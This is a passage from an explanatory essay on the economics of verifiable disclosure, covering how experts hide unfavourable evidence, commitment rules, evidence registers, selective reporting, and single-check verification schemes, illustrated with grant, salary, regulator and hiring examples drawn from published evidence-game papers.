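Concealment also affects what experts do before they report. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a manager who cares only about the firm's immediate valuation picks one of two projects. One is worth 4 for certain, and the other is worth 6 or 0 with equal probability. If the market expects the safe project, it values a silent firm at 4. A manager who secretly picks the risky project can then show a 6 or hide a 0, so the firm is never valued below 4. So the market cannot count on the manager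 to pick the safe project, even though it is worth more on average. In models of this type, however, the firm's expected value in equilibrium never falls below half of the best available.

The chance of holding proof can also depend on the expert's effort. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model by Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik in which an overseer may prefer an expert that initially disagrees with it. Such an expert works harder to find evidence because it expects the evidence to persuade the overseer. It also hides more of what it finds, so the overseer has to weigh the extra effort against the extra concealment.

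### Would a binding rule help?

A foundation that can commit might announce that silence brings no grant. Every adviser with a certificate would then show it, but advisers without one would get nothing. At q = 0.9 the loss would be 0.033, compared with 0.019 when the foundation makes no announcement. A lenient rule that gives 0.5 after silence is even worse, with a loss of 0.046. The grant after silence that minimizes the loss solves the same equation as v*, so the foundation would commit to the grant it already makes without an announcement.

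Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, prove this for a wide class of problems. In these problems, the expert wants the highest possible reward whatever it knows, and it can show all of its evidence or pretend to have less. For any beliefs about the expert, one reward is best for the overseer, and the overseer is worse off the further the actual reward is from that one in either direction.

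In one example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60. A quarter have good news, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad news and are worth 30. Professors with bad news keep quiet, and the dean cannot tell them from those with no evidence, so the dean pays anyone who stays silent 50, the average worth of that group.

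To get professors to reveal bad news, the dean would have to pay more for bad news than for silence. But professors without evidence are worth more than those with bad news, so any such rule moves at least one salary in the wrong direction. In general, the overseer's best rule treats experts with more evidence differently from experts with less only if those with more evidence deserve more.

Hart and colleagues apply this to the right to silence. In the United States, a jury may not treat a defendant's refusal to speak as evidence of guilt. This commits the jury to the lenient rule, and Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should let juries infer guilt from silence. Their argument considers only the accuracy of verdicts, and there are other reasons to have such a right.

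Commitment fails to help the overseer only when compared with the right equilibrium, and there may be others. Suppose some professors have both an acceptance and a rejection, and are worth 42. All professors saying nothing and earning the average of 60 can then be an equilibrium. If one showed an acceptance, the dean would suspect a hidden rejection and pay less than 60. Hart and colleagues exclude this outcome by requiring equilibria to be "truth-leaning", which means that an expert who does equally well by telling the whole truth tells it, and the overseer takes unexpected evidence at face value. A professor who has only an acceptance can then show it and earn its full value, so universal silence is no longer an equilibrium.

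*Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) supports the same outcomes without assuming any preference for the truth. It rejects an equilibrium if some group of types could all gain by announcing a different strategy that only they are able and willing to follow, provided the overseer interprets the announcement correctly. In evidence games, every truth-leaning outcome passes this test.

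The value of a binding rule also depends on what counts as an error. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, adapted here for the foundation, quality is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Advisers at 1,000 cannot prove anything, and all the others hold certificates. Quality is 1,000 with probability 2/1001 and takes each of the other values with probability 1/1001.

Suppose the foundation gains only if the grant matches the quality exactly. After silence, the most likely quality is always 1,000, so the foundation gives 1,000. Every adviser then stays silent, and the foundation is right 0.2% of the time. If it committed to giving nothing after silence, the other advisers would show their certificates, and the foundation would be right 99.8% of the time.

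Under squared error, the same commitment does harm. Without it, the advisers from 1 to 61 stay silent along with those at 1,000, and the foundation gives about 62 after silence, with a mean squared error of about 1,835. With the commitment, the error rises to about 1,998 because the foundation is now wrong by 1,000 about the best projects.

Even with squared error, a binding rule can help if the expert does not always want more. In an example from Hart and colleagues, two types of professor are equally common: one has no evidence and is worth 60, and the other has bad news and is worth 30. The second wants a salary near 50, because a higher one would bring unwelcome duties. Without commitment, this professor hides the bad news, the dean pays both types 45, and the mean squared error is 225. If the dean commits to paying 70 after silence, the professor with bad news is just as happy to reveal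 it and earn 30 as to hide it and earn 70, and the error can fall to 50. The rule must be binding because the dean would rather pay 60 after silence.

Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, helps explain the difference. Under some technical conditions, commitment has no value if small changes to the best rule cannot make the overseer's payoff jump. In the last example it does jump. If the dean offered 69 instead of 70, the professor with bad news would hide it again, and the error would rise to 801. (Rules for costly checks are another matter, because an overseer who expects honest reports has no reason to pay for checking them.)

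When the decision is yes or no, withholding can make evidence worthless. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) describes a regulator that must approve or reject an aircraft design. Half of designs are good. The manufacturer of a bad one has evidence of the fault with probability 2/3 and can hide it. The regulator gains 1 by approving a good design and loses 2 by approving a bad one, so it needs to be at least two-thirds sure that a design is good before approving it.

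If manufacturers showed all their bad evidence, a design from a silent manufacturer would have a 75% chance of being good, and the regulator would approve it. But then every manufacturer with bad evidence would hide it, the chance would fall to 50%, and the regulator would reject the design. In every equilibrium the regulator rejects all designs, including the good ones. No truth-leaning equilibrium exists, because truth-leaning manufacturers would reveal their bad evidence if the regulator rejected everything anyway, and the regulator would then approve designs from silent manufacturers.

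### Guessing wrong about how much proof exists

The foundation needs to know q to interpret silence correctly, but a non-expert may have little idea what q is. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, finds that an overseer who expects the expert to have more evidence responds less favorably to every message, whatever the overseer's own preferences. An expert therefore benefits if the overseer thinks evidence is scarce.

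Suppose nine advisers in ten have certificates but the foundation thinks only half do. It gives 0.414 when an adviser shows no certificate, and the advisers, who know this, hide every certificate below 0.414. The loss is 0.030, compared with 0.019 if the foundation knew the true share. The table gives the loss for other mistakes about the share.

| What the foundation believes | Loss if q is really 0.5 | Loss if q is really 0.9 |
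|---|---|---|
| Silence means nothing | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| q = 0.5 | 0.057 | 0.030 |
| q = 0.9 | 0.078 | 0.019 |
| q = 0.99 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Everyone has proof | 0.167 | 0.033 |

Too much suspicion can do more harm than too little. Assuming the worst after every silence makes an adviser who is known to have proof reveal everything, but it is risky when the foundation doesn't know whether the adviser has any. The foundation's loss is then (1 − q)/3, where q is the share of advisers who hold proof. If q is below three-quarters, that is more than the 0.083 it would lose with no adviser.

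### Making withheld evidence visible

A simple remedy is to require advisers who show no certificate to state that they looked and found nothing. This alone changes little, because an adviser hiding a bad result can say the same. The statement helps if the foundation may later discover that it was false and can punish the adviser. For complete honesty, the expected penalty must be at least half of the largest possible grant. If everyone with a certificate showed it, an adviser who showed none would receive a grant of 0.5, so the adviser with the worst project would gain that much by hiding the certificate.

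Higher penalties can also reduce disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a 2017 result by Dye, in which sellers disclose less when they must pay higher damages for withholding information. Damages insure buyers, who therefore pay more for an asset when its seller stays silent, and this makes silence more attractive. In the paper's own model, however, higher damages can lead a firm to switch sooner from selective to full disclosure. The effect seems to depend on how the penalty is designed, so I would not assume that a larger fine always brings out more evidence.

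People who have no evidence can benefit when others must show theirs. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a model of college entrance tests by Hector Chade and Kym Pram. Students who expect to do badly don't take the test, and they prefer a rule that makes all test-takers reveal their scores. Without that rule, universities cannot tell them from students who took the test, failed, and hid their scores.

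Outside news can expose withholding after the fact. Jung and Kwon suggest that if investors learn bad news independently and managers then reveal that things are not as bad as feared, investors can tell that the managers had withheld information. For example, an adviser with a certificate for 0.2 hides it while silence brings a grant of 0.24. If similar projects fail and the foundation lowers the grant it gives after silence to 0.15, the adviser reveals the certificate. This helps only with moderately bad news, because an adviser with a certificate for 0.05 still says nothing.

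A log or register reduces this doubt. If every trial goes on a public list before anyone knows its result, the foundation knows which advisers have certificates, even though it can't see what is in them. Among those advisers silence unravels completely, and the others receive the 0.5 that they deserve on average. With q = 0.9, the loss falls from 0.019 to 0.0083, the same as if all advisers were candid. In Jiang's aircraft example, a log revealing which manufacturers have bad evidence would let the regulator approve the rest. The regulator would then gain an average of 1/6 per design instead of nothing, compared with 1/2 under perfect information.

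The list has to be nearly complete. If it contains a random half of the trials, the loss is still 0.016, because an adviser whose trial is missing from the list can pass for one who never ran a trial. If it contains nine trials in ten, the loss is 0.011.

A register is also more useful when the expert can keep testing. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the expert may run additional experiments, and the overseer learns of one only if the expert discloses its outcome. The paper defines a "naive belief" as what the overseer would conclude if it thought it had seen every result. A complete register would let the overseer check whether it had seen them all, instead of having to guess how many results the expert chose from.

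## Does an expert with more evidence to choose from reveal less?

Suppose a treatment is as likely to work as not. Each trial succeeds with probability 0.6 if the treatment works and 0.3 if it doesn't. An adviser shows the foundation three successful trials. If the adviser ran only those three, the odds that the treatment works rise from even to 8 to 1, because each success is twice as likely if the treatment works.

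If the adviser ran twenty trials and picked three successes to show, the same documents are almost no evidence that the treatment works. A working treatment would almost always produce at least three successes in twenty trials, but a useless one would do so 96% of the time, so the odds are only 1.04 to 1.

| Trials the adviser ran | Odds after three successes | Chance that the treatment works |
|---|---|---|
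| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 5 | 4.2 to 1 | 81% |
| 10 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 20 | 1.04 to 1 | 51% |

The adviser with twenty trials knows far more than the adviser with three, but teaches the foundation less. When the foundation judges whether the treatment works, it is wrong half the time with no evidence, 28% of the time when it sees all the results from the adviser with three trials, and 48% of the time when it sees the best three of twenty. If it could read all twenty, it would be wrong only 8.5% of the time.

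A foundation that knows the number of trials can protect itself by asking for more successes. In twenty trials, a useless treatment produces six successes on average and a working one twelve. If the foundation requires six, its error rate is 29%, about the same as if it had seen every result from only three trials. If it requires nine, the rate falls to 8.5%, as low as if it had seen all twenty results. The number it needs grows with the number of trials, reaching about ninety if the adviser ran 200.

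### When results differ in size

In this example, all successes look the same. When results differ in size, the best result from a large collection can still be informative. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) studies an expert who holds many true reports and can pass on only one. Each report equals the fact plus a random error, and the expert wants a decision that differs by a fixed amount from the one the overseer wants.

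An expert with many reports almost certainly has one close to the truth, but doesn't send it. If the overseer took reports at face value, an expert who wanted a higher decision would send a report that was slightly too high. Once the overseer learned to subtract the usual exaggeration, the expert would send a higher report still, and so on until it was sending something close to its highest. Even a small bias causes this, whereas an expert who can prove the exact fact reveals it even when heavily biased.

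The overseer corrects for the exaggeration, so it isn't misled on average, but it does lose precision. How much it loses depends on how common extreme errors are. The table compares normal (bell-shaped) errors with Laplace errors, which produce extreme values more often. It gives the overseer's mean squared error, assuming that the overseer knows nothing beforehand and that a single random report would leave an error of 1.

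| What the overseer sees | Normal errors | Laplace errors |
|---|---|---|
| One report at random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The highest of 20 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| The highest of 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| The middle one of 3 | 0.45 | 0.32 |

With normal errors, an expert with more reports to choose from reveals more, but still much less than the expert could, since the average of twenty reports would leave an error of only 0.05. With Laplace errors, going from twenty reports to a thousand doesn't help, and an unbiased adviser who sends the middle one of three reports is more useful than a biased expert with a thousand. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that when extreme errors are common, overseers can prefer a poorly informed adviser who shares their aims.

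An expert who can submit a whole file of data can still mislead by leaving some out. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, shows that experts with large datasets drop observations until the rest look like the data a better state would produce. Suppose an adviser runs 100 trials of the useless treatment and gets 30 successes. The adviser can hide 50 of the failures and submit 30 successes and 20 failures, which matches the 60% success rate expected from a working treatment. An honest adviser who ran only 50 trials of a working treatment may have an identical file. In Gao's model, experts with little data disclose all of it and still face skepticism, while those with large datasets benefit from being able to hide some of theirs.

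### Giving the expert less choice

Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, ask how much freedom an expert should have in choosing what to disclose. In their model, as described in a survey by Ben-Porath and colleagues, a seller's product has several attributes, each good or bad, and its value is the number of good ones. The seller has time to prove only one attribute.

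Suppose there are ten attributes, each equally likely to be good or bad. In one equilibrium, the seller proves a good attribute picked at random. The buyer then learns only that the attributes are not all bad, which was already 99.9% certain.

In a subtler equilibrium, the seller goes through the attributes in an order that both sides know and proves the first good one. If it proves the fourth, the buyer infers that the first three are bad and expects four good attributes in total, counting the fourth and half of the remaining six. If the seller proves the first, the buyer expects 5.5. The seller therefore always wants to show its earliest good attribute, so no one has to enforce the convention.

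| What the seller may show | Share of the buyer's squared error removed |
|---|---|
| Any good attribute, picked at random | 1% |
| Attribute 1 only, good or bad | 10% |
| A good attribute from the first two, picked at random | 13% |
| The first good attribute in the agreed order | 20% |

A rule that limits the seller's choice to two attributes works better than free choice among ten because more sellers then have nothing good to show. One seller in four has two bad attributes and has to reveal this, compared with one in 1,024 when there are ten to choose from. A choice of two also works better than a choice of one, because a seller who shows nothing good reveals two bad attributes instead of one.

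The agreed order works even better, but only if the overseer knows it. A foundation could set such an order by sending its adviser a ranked list of questions. If the adviser answers only the fifth, the foundation can infer that the answers to the first four are unfavorable.

### Gathering evidence in secret

Experts can also produce new evidence until they have something good to show. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025), in *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, study an expert who pays for each result and presents only the best one. The overseer never learns how many results the expert paid for.

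The cost of testing can make such evidence informative. Suppose an adviser knows whether its treatment works and can keep running trials until it has three successes. This takes five trials on average with a working treatment and ten with a useless one. If each trial costs between a tenth and a fifth of what approval is worth to the adviser, testing pays only if the treatment works. Three successes then prove that it works, even though the foundation doesn't know how many trials the adviser ran. If trials are cheaper, advisers with useless treatments also test, and three successes are weaker evidence that a treatment works.

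Lauermann and Wolinsky find that when the expert starts out as uninformed as the overseer, there is always an equilibrium in which the overseer learns something. The expert spends a considerable amount even if each result is cheap, and on average gains nothing from the spending, because the overseer's beliefs must average out to what they were at the start. If the overseer could see the number of results, the total cost would be small. When the expert already knows the facts, its choice of how much to test can make the best result either more or less informative. The best result becomes less informative when experts with bad facts can easily imitate those with good facts by testing more.

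Secrecy can also increase the amount of research. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou 2023) summarizes a 2009 study by Emeric Henry in which the expert sometimes does extra research because the overseer suspects it of hiding results. Che and Kartik similarly argue that experts who disagree with the overseer search harder. But more research helps the overseer only if it can see enough of the results. In the treatment example, going from three trials to twenty makes the foundation's judgment much better if it can ask for nine successes and much worse if it can read only three.

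Lou restricts what the expert can hide. The expert must show its results in the order it obtained them, but can end the record wherever it likes. In his example, a professor has a 20% chance of having done good research. The dean gives a small raise if the research is at least 40% likely to be good and a big raise if it is at least 80% likely. The professor values the small raise at 1 and the big raise at 1.2.

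If the dean can see which tests the professor takes, the professor does best with a lenient test passed by all good research and three-eighths of bad research. The professor passes half the time. Research that passes is good with probability 40%, which is just enough for a small raise.

If the professor tests in secret, this plan fails. After passing, the professor would take a second, conclusive test and reveal it only if the result was good. A dean who sees only the first pass would suspect that the professor failed the second test. The professor does best with a strict test that only one in sixteen bad projects passes. After a pass, the chance that the research is good rises to 80%, and the professor gets a big enough raise to have no reason to test further. The project passes only a quarter of the time, and the average benefit falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Secret testing gives the dean stronger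 evidence here, but only because the professor can't cut failures from the start or middle of the record.

In Escudé (2024), *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, the expert privately chooses what to learn. If it can prove something better than what the overseer already believes, it reveals everything it has learned. It influences the decision by choosing what not to learn, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who designs the investigation to win more convictions.

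Escudé finds that the overseer does best when only conclusive good news is credible. If the judge in that example could believe only certain proof of guilt, the prosecutor would investigate fully, and the judge would convict only the guilty. The result assumes that the expert can learn the whole truth without effort or expense. In a field where no test is conclusive, the same standard would leave the overseer with no usable evidence.

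### Choosing projects for what they can prove

The ability to hide bad results also affects which projects an expert undertakes, as with the manager who is tempted to swap a sure 4 for an even chance of 6 or 0. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2018) work out how large a loss this temptation causes in *Disclosure and Choice*.

If the manager gets proof of the outcome with probability q and the market expects the safe project, secretly switching to the gamble raises the average valuation from 4 to 4 + q. If q is at most one half, the manager chooses the gamble in the only equilibrium. Because the market expects this, the firm's average valuation is 3, and the manager would be better off if hiding evidence were impossible. At higher values of q, the manager chooses randomly between the two projects. If q is 0.9, the manager gambles one time in five, and the firm is worth 3.8 on average.

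Ben-Porath and colleagues give a short proof, for the case where the manager picks one project for certain, that this loss never exceeds half of the best available value. Suppose C is the average worth of the chosen project, B is that of the best project, and s is the market's valuation when the manager stays silent. A manager with proof receives the larger of the project's outcome and s. This averages at most C + s for the chosen project and at least B for the best one, so the manager would switch if C + s were below B. Silence never raises the market's valuation, so s is at most C. Therefore 2C is at least B.

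The loss can approach half. Suppose a gamble pays 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 1 on average, and the manager gets proof one time in ten. There is an equilibrium in which the manager prefers this gamble to a project worth 1.89 for certain. Tying the manager's reward partly to the final outcome limits the loss. If the outcome has a quarter of the weight, the chosen project is always worth at least 75% of the best one.

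The loss can be much larger when projects differ in how much proof they produce. Suppose the manager can never prove the outcome of the project worth a sure 4, but can always prove the outcome of a gamble worth 0.2 or 0 with equal probability. If the market expects the gamble, it takes silence to mean 0. The manager would then receive a valuation of 0 for choosing the sure 4, and so picks the gamble, which is worth 0.1 on average. An overseer who insists on evidence may therefore get worse projects because they are easier to document.

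A rival who wants a low valuation can correct the manager's bias toward gambles. If the rival is as likely as the manager to obtain proof, the manager picks the best project. But if only the rival can obtain proof, the manager becomes too cautious, because the rival hides successes and reveals any failure it can prove.

### Evidence about the other options

Callander, Lambert and Matouschek (2020), in *The Power of Referential Advice*, study experts who support a recommendation with true evidence about the alternatives. To illustrate their abstract model, suppose a ministry wants to cut pollution by exactly 1 unit and must decide how strict a rule to adopt. An agency knows what every rule would achieve and wants the mildest one. It can prove the effect of any rule it chooses and stay silent about the rest.

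A rule of strictness d cuts pollution by d on average, with a variance of 0.5d. Rules of similar strictness have similar effects, though a slightly stricter rule sometimes achieves less. Without advice, the ministry chooses strictness 0.75, because a stricter rule would get closer to the target on average but its effect would be too uncertain. The ministry's expected squared miss is then 0.44.

Suppose the agency may prove the effect of only one rule, the one it recommends. When there are many rules to choose from, the worst the ministry can expect is a rule that cuts pollution by 0.75, which gives a squared miss of 0.06. The agency can't get the ministry to accept a smaller cut. If it recommended a rule that cuts pollution by 0.5, the squared miss would be 0.25, and the ministry would prefer a somewhat stricter, untested rule with an expected squared miss of 0.19.

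Now suppose the agency can also show that the effect falls back to 0.375 under the next few stricter rules. To get closer to its target, the ministry would have to try even stricter rules whose effects it hasn't seen, starting from a lower known effect. Its expected squared miss from doing so rises to 0.25, the same as under the rule that achieves 0.5, so it might as well accept that rule. The agency may know of a stricter rule that achieves exactly 1, but the ministry can still end up with 0.5 when all the evidence it sees is true and it interprets that evidence correctly.

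An expert can reveal options starting with the mildest and stop as soon as the overseer no longer wants to look further. Callander and colleagues show that this strategy always serves the expert at least as well as its best bare recommendation would. More often than not, the overseer ends up worse off than if it had received no advice. It still listens because the advice protects it from rare disasters.

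In a blog post for the London School of Economics, Callander, Lambert and Matouschek advise leaders to ask only for a recommendation and to prefer an executive summary to a long report. This makes sense for an overseer who can't obtain the complete file, because the expert selected the extra pages. Their model also has an equilibrium in which the expert reveals everything, but it requires the overseer to be extremely suspicious of any other message. The advice also depends on the overseer being willing to try something the expert hasn't tested for it. A ministry that would never adopt an untested rule can't threaten to do so, and the agency could keep the existing rule in place by showing it nothing.

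## How much can an overseer learn by checking a single claim?

An overseer can choose which of the expert's claims to check, instead of letting the expert choose what evidence to show. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a small version of this problem in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*. The overseer has time to check only one of the two facts that its decision depends on, and the expert wants a yes whatever the facts are. An employer, for example, may have time to interview only one of an applicant's two former bosses. The model has no fines, so the worst that can happen to a liar is a refusal.

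### Two scores and one check

Suppose a project has a score between 0 and 1 for its design and another for its team, and every combination is equally likely. The foundation wants to fund the project if the two scores add up to at least 1, but it can verify only one score.

If the adviser says nothing, the best the foundation can do is check one score, such as the design score, and fund the project if that score is at least 0.5. It then makes the wrong decision about one project in four.

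Now suppose the adviser can choose which score the foundation checks. It will choose the higher one, so the foundation has to raise the bar. If the bar stayed at 0.5, the foundation would fund every good project but also half of the bad ones, and it would still be wrong a quarter of the time. The best bar is 2/3, which reduces the errors to one project in six. The foundation then wrongly funds an adviser with scores of 0.7 and 0.1, and wrongly refuses one with scores of 0.6 and 0.6.

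Glazer and Rubinstein use what they call the L-principle to prove that no other rule does better. The principle compares three projects. The first has a design score of i and a team score of j, and deserves funding. The second has the same design score, but its team score makes it a bad project. The third has the same team score as the first, but its design score makes it a bad project. On a chart of the two scores, the three projects form the corners of an L.

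Suppose the adviser with the good project makes whatever claim serves the project best. If the foundation rejects the project, it makes a mistake. If it checks the design and approves the project, it would also approve the bad project with the same design, because that project's adviser can make the same claim. If it checks the team and approves the project, it would likewise approve the bad project with the same team. However it responds, the foundation therefore makes a mistake about at least one of the three projects.

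In symbols, let r be the probability that the foundation refuses the good project. Let a₀ be the probability that it funds the project without checking, and a₁ and a₂ the probabilities that it funds the project after checking the design or the team. These four add up to 1. The chance of a mistake is r for the good project, at least a₀ + a₁ for the bad project with the same design, and at least a₀ + a₂ for the one with the same team. Adding these gives

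r + (a₀ + a₁) + (a₀ + a₂) = 1 + a₀ ≥ 1.

So under any rule, the chances of a mistake about the three projects add up to at least 1. In the example, half of all projects can be sorted into separate L's. The foundation must be wrong about at least a third of these projects, or a sixth of all projects.

In any problem with two facts, the foundation can also guarantee that it is wrong about at most 1/3 of projects, whereas a foundation that checks nothing can be wrong about half. Suppose a share d of projects deserves funding. If the foundation refuses everyone, it is wrong about d of them. It could instead ask each adviser for both facts and check one, chosen by a coin toss. It would then fund every good project, and bad ones would get through at most half the time, because an adviser has to misstate at least one fact to make a bad project look good. The foundation would be wrong about at most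 (1 − d)/2 of all projects. The smaller of d and (1 − d)/2 is never more than 1/3, so the foundation can stay within that limit by choosing between these two policies.

### When the check must be random

The foundation doesn't need the coin in the example with scores, but it would need one if neither fact meant much without the other. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a lawyer who claims that two witnesses contradict each other. The judge should release the suspect only if they do, but has time to investigate only one witness. Suppose each witness gave the time of the crime as morning, noon or night, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The witnesses agree in three of the nine.

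Learning what one witness said doesn't help the judge work out whether the two agree. Without the lawyer's help, the judge can do no better than release everyone, which is wrong a third of the time.

Suppose the judge asks the lawyer what both witnesses said, then tosses a coin to decide which one to investigate. If the witnesses contradict each other, the lawyer tells the truth and always wins. If both said "noon", the lawyer has to misreport one of them to win, and the judge catches the lie half the time. The judge is now wrong in only one case in six.

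If the lawyer could predict which witness the judge will check, the lawyer would misreport the other one. The best rule without a coin is to release the suspect if the lawyer can point to a witness who did not say "noon", but this rule is wrong in two cases in nine. With the coin, the lawyer has to commit to a story about both witnesses even though the judge checks only one.

A single check is sometimes worthless. If the judge should release only suspects whose witnesses agree, six lawyers in nine have a reason to lie. Half of them get past the coin-toss check, so the judge is wrong a third of the time, the same error rate as refusing to release anyone.

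Random checking can also reduce errors when there are more than two facts. Suppose a project has three features, each equally likely to be good or bad, and deserves funding if at least two are good. If the adviser names two features as good and the foundation checks one of them at random, it makes the wrong decision on about 19% of projects. The best rule without chance has an error rate of 25%, and the foundation could match that by checking one feature and ignoring the adviser.

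### Would the overseer follow its own rule?

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when the number of types is finite, there is always a best rule that the overseer would still be willing to follow after hearing the expert's claim, even without any commitment to do so.

In the example with scores, suppose the adviser points to its higher score and the foundation finds it is t. The other score is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to t, so the chance that the project deserves funding is 2 − 1/t. This chance is at least one half if and only if t is at least 2/3, so the foundation wants to apply the bar it announced.

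The judge is willing to toss the coin if lawyers who have to lie spread their lies evenly between the two witnesses. Two-thirds of the claims are then true, a sixth are false about one witness and a sixth are false about the other. Investigating either witness leaves a one-in-six chance of a wrong decision, compared with one in three if the judge just believes the lawyer. Since the judge has no reason to prefer either witness, the rule depends on the judge choosing to toss fairly.

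In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2006) return to experts who choose what to show, and find that the overseer never needs to randomize when dealing with them. Suppose five reviewers have judged a project, each is equally likely to be for or against it, and the foundation wants to fund it if at least three are in favor. The adviser can show only two reviews. If the foundation funded the project whenever the adviser showed two favorable reviews, it would be wrong 31% of the time.

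The overseer does better if it divides the reviewers into a panel of three and a panel of two, and requires two favorable reviews from the same panel. Every project with three or more favorable reviews can meet this requirement, but only four of the ten possible pairs of reviews come from a single panel. The error rate falls to 12.5%, the lowest possible. As in Fishman and Hagerty's model, the overseer gains by narrowing the expert's choice.

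The overseer would also follow these rules voluntarily if the decision is yes or no, but might not if there is a third option. Suppose a foundation can give a large grant, a small grant or nothing. Four advisers in ten deserve a large grant but can show only a basic file. The rest deserve a small grant and can show either a basic or a detailed file. The best rule gives nothing for a basic file, so that advisers who deserve a small grant show the detailed one. But then everyone who shows a basic file deserves a large grant, and the foundation would rather give them one than follow the rule. *Mechanisms with Evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2019) identifies a wider class of problems, with any number of experts, in which the overseer does not need to commit to a rule in advance or to randomize.

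### Letting the expert set the odds

An overseer making a graded decision, such as setting a salary, can sometimes learn everything from one check, but a yes-or-no decision limits how much one check can reveal. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) illustrates this with a firm hiring a programmer. The candidate knows their math and coding skills, each between 0 and 1, and wants the firm to think the total is as high as possible. The firm has time for only one test.

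If the firm always tests math, it learns nothing about coding, and its estimate of the total has a mean squared error of 0.083. If it lets the candidate pick the test, the candidate picks their better subject, so the firm also learns that the other skill is lower, and the error falls to 0.042.

The error falls to zero if the firm lets the candidate choose the odds of each test. The firm asks the candidate what share of their total skill is math, and gives the math test with that probability. For example, a candidate with a math skill of 0.6 and a coding skill of 0.2 has a true math share of 3/4. If the firm gives the math test, it sees 0.6 and infers that coding is a third of that, 0.2. If it gives the coding test, it sees 0.2 and infers that math is three times that, 0.6. Either way, it learns that the total is 0.8.

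Suppose the candidate reports a share of 1/2 instead, claiming to be equally good at both. Half the time the firm sees 0.6 in math and infers a total of 1.2. The other half, it sees 0.2 in coding and infers a total of 0.4. The average is 0.8, exactly what the truth would have earned. In general, a candidate with skills x and y who reports a share q makes an average impression of

q × (x/q) + (1 − q) × (y/(1 − q)) = x + y.

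If a candidate claims more coding skill than they have, a good math result looks more impressive, but they are also more likely to be tested on coding, where they are weak. These two effects cancel, so the candidate can't gain by lying. The same method works for any number of skills, still with a single test.

The firm doesn't need to know how common each level of skill is, and can even be wrong about it without harm. It also doesn't have to commit in advance to how it will choose a test, because it learns everything from either test and has no reason to prefer one. A candidate who dislikes risk is even less tempted to lie, because lying makes it uncertain what impression the firm will form.

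The firm has to know exactly what the candidate wants. Suppose the candidate is paid for twice their math skill plus their coding skill, but the firm designs the odds for a simple total of the two. A candidate with skills of 0.6 in math and 0.2 in coding would earn 1.40 by telling the truth, but can average 1.44 by reporting a math share of 4/5.

A hiring threshold does more damage. Suppose the firm hires anyone whose total appears to be at least 1. An honest report gives this candidate no chance of being hired. If they report a share of 0.6, the math test comes up 60% of the time, and when it does, the firm infers a total of exactly 1 and hires them.

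### Why it matters how skills combine

The method also fails when a candidate's value is the product of the two skills. This candidate's true value is then 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If they report a share of 1/2, the firm infers either two skills of 0.6 from the math test, for a value of 0.36, or two skills of 0.2 from the coding test, for a value of 0.04. The average is 0.20, so the candidate gains by lying.

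No other odds would solve this. A candidate with perfect math and no coding skill is worth nothing, so they have nothing to lose by claiming to have both skills at level 1, which would make them worth 1. The firm can deter this candidate only by always testing coding. But to deter a candidate with perfect coding and no math skill, it must always test math, and it can test only one skill.

Carroll and Egorov show that the firm can learn everything if the candidate's payoff is submodular, meaning that being better at one skill never makes an improvement in another worth more. This includes the borderline case where the payoff is the sum of the skills. If the payoff is strictly supermodular, meaning that being better at one skill always makes an improvement in another worth more, the firm can never learn everything.

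With only two skills, full learning is possible if and only if every candidate is worth no more than the sum of what each skill would be worth alone. For example, if only the better skill counts, the firm can learn everything by testing the skill that the candidate says is higher. If only the weaker skill counts, each skill is worthless alone, so full learning is impossible. Carroll and Egorov leave open how much the overseer can learn at best when it cannot learn everything.

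In their general method for submodular payoffs, the candidate reports every skill, and the firm treats anyone caught in a false statement as having no skill at all. This is fragile, because a candidate with a math skill of 0.60 who honestly believes it is 0.61 would look worthless. The firm also has little reason to run the test if testing costs anything, because it already expects the report to be true.

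Asking for odds avoids both problems. Almost any test result fits some honest candidate, so a small mistake leads to only a small error, and the firm can still learn from the test. Carroll and Egorov extend this version to submodular payoffs that change smoothly with each skill.

### Talk that steers the check

Ball and Gao study a yes-or-no decision by a buyer who can't commit to a strategy in advance. The product has any number of attributes, each good or bad. The paper finds a family of "top-k" equilibria, in which the seller names the product's k best attributes, breaking ties at random, without ranking them or saying whether they are good. The buyer inspects one of the k at random and buys only if it is good.

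The seller is honest because naming its best attributes gives the inspected one the best chance of being good. The buyer treats a bad result as very bad news, because the attributes the seller left out must be at least as bad.

Suppose a product has four attributes, and each good one is worth 1 to the buyer. The product is equally likely to have zero, one, two, three or four good attributes. The price is 1.5, so the buyer wants the product only if at least two attributes are good.

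| What the buyer does | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Buys without checking | 100% | 0.50 |
| Checks one attribute at random | 50% | 0.75 |
| Checks one of the seller's best three | 60% | 0.83 |
| Checks one of the seller's best two | 70% | 0.85 |
| Checks the seller's best attribute | 80% | 0.80 |
| Checks two attributes at random | 67% | 0.83 |
| Checks both of the seller's best two | 60% | 0.90 |
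| Knows everything | 60% | 0.90 |

Both the seller and the buyer do better when the seller talks than they do with a random check. The seller does best by naming one attribute, but a buyer who can make only one check would prefer to hear two.

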